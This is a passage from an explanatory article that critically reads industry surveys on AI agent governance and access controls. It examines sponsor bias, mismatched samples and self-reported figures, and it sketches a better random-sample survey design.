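These two wishes can be compatible. With a standard set of permissions for low-risk agents, the shop could approve one in a day and keep the longer review for agents that make payments. But a company that shortens its reviews before it has those permissions is likely to end up with weaker control.

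In Avanade's survey, 45% of respondents included strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, while 26% included deploying AI as quickly as possible. Companies can call governance a priority without acting on it, so their actions are better evidence. In Illumio's survey, 70% now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, and roughly three in ten would let it change a production environment without anyone checking.

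Among companies in Avanade's survey that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 46% reported security, privacy or compliance problems, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Pogorelec gives no rates for companies that moved slowly, so these figures do not show that speed caused the problems.

Organisations can also officially permit AI before they have rules for it. Compare the Cloud's *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit* (2026) covers the 681 Europeans who answered ISACA's poll in February. It reports that 82% of their organisations formally permit AI at work, but fewer than half have a policy governing it.

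### Who pays and who answers

Most of the sponsors sell something a worried reader might buy. IBM sells security software, Deloitte and Avanade advise companies on AI, and ISACA offers courses on AI governance. This is a reason for caution, but there is no sign any of them invented results. A sponsor has more influence through its choice of questions and headlines. For example, Avanade could have led with the 45% who put governance among their highest priorities, but that figure is a weaker argument for hiring a consultant.

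IBM's announcement reports that 85% of organisations plan to spend more on security after becoming aware of what the newest AI models can do in cyber attacks, compared with 64% before. The two figures cover different groups, so they do not show an increase among the same organisations. The 64% comes from all 602 organisations in the original sample. According to ComplexDiscovery, 456 of those answered a follow-up survey, and the 85% comes from the 356 or so of them that knew about the models. 85% of that group is about 303 organisations, or half of the original sample.

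Every figure also depends on people describing their own employers. An executive may exaggerate the company's controls to look competent, while a security manager may understate them to get a bigger budget. Nobody appears to have checked the answers, for instance by asking to see the policy or watching someone shut down an agent.

A large sample does not solve these problems. ISACA quoted a margin of error of two percentage points for its 2024 poll, which had 3,270 responses. That margin accounts only for chance in random sampling, not for the possibility that people who answer an online poll about AI work at unusual organisations.

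None of these figures comes from official statistics or a random sample of businesses, so they cannot establish what share of organisations run agents without governance. The AI Agent Index cannot establish this either, because it covers products, not the organisations that use them.

A better survey would sample companies at random from a business register. Researchers would first ask each company whether it has an agent that can change records, send messages or spend money. They would then ask those that do about particular controls, and verify some of the answers. To measure the share with a given control to within three percentage points, they would need about 1,070 companies that use agents. If 23% of businesses use agents, they would need answers from about 4,600 businesses.

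### Reading the next headline

IBM will probably publish another edition of its study in the summer of 2027, which could lead to a headline such as "AI governance slips again as only 28% of companies have a policy". Those "companies" would be organisations that had suffered a breach, and most of them would not have been in the 2026 study. A fall from 32% to 28% could be due to chance even if both samples were random. The share with a policy in development would also matter, because most of the other 72% could be about to finish one.

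If a headline percentage about agents includes companies that only plan to run them, or that use AI only as a chatbot, it cannot show how many agents are working without controls.

The most useful figures are about controls that an outsider could verify. "15% have automatic circuit breakers" is more informative than "57% have weak governance", although both come from the same 298 people, because a test can show whether a circuit breaker stops a runaway agent. A manager can run that test on her own company's agents, and she will learn more about her company's risk from it than from any of these percentages.
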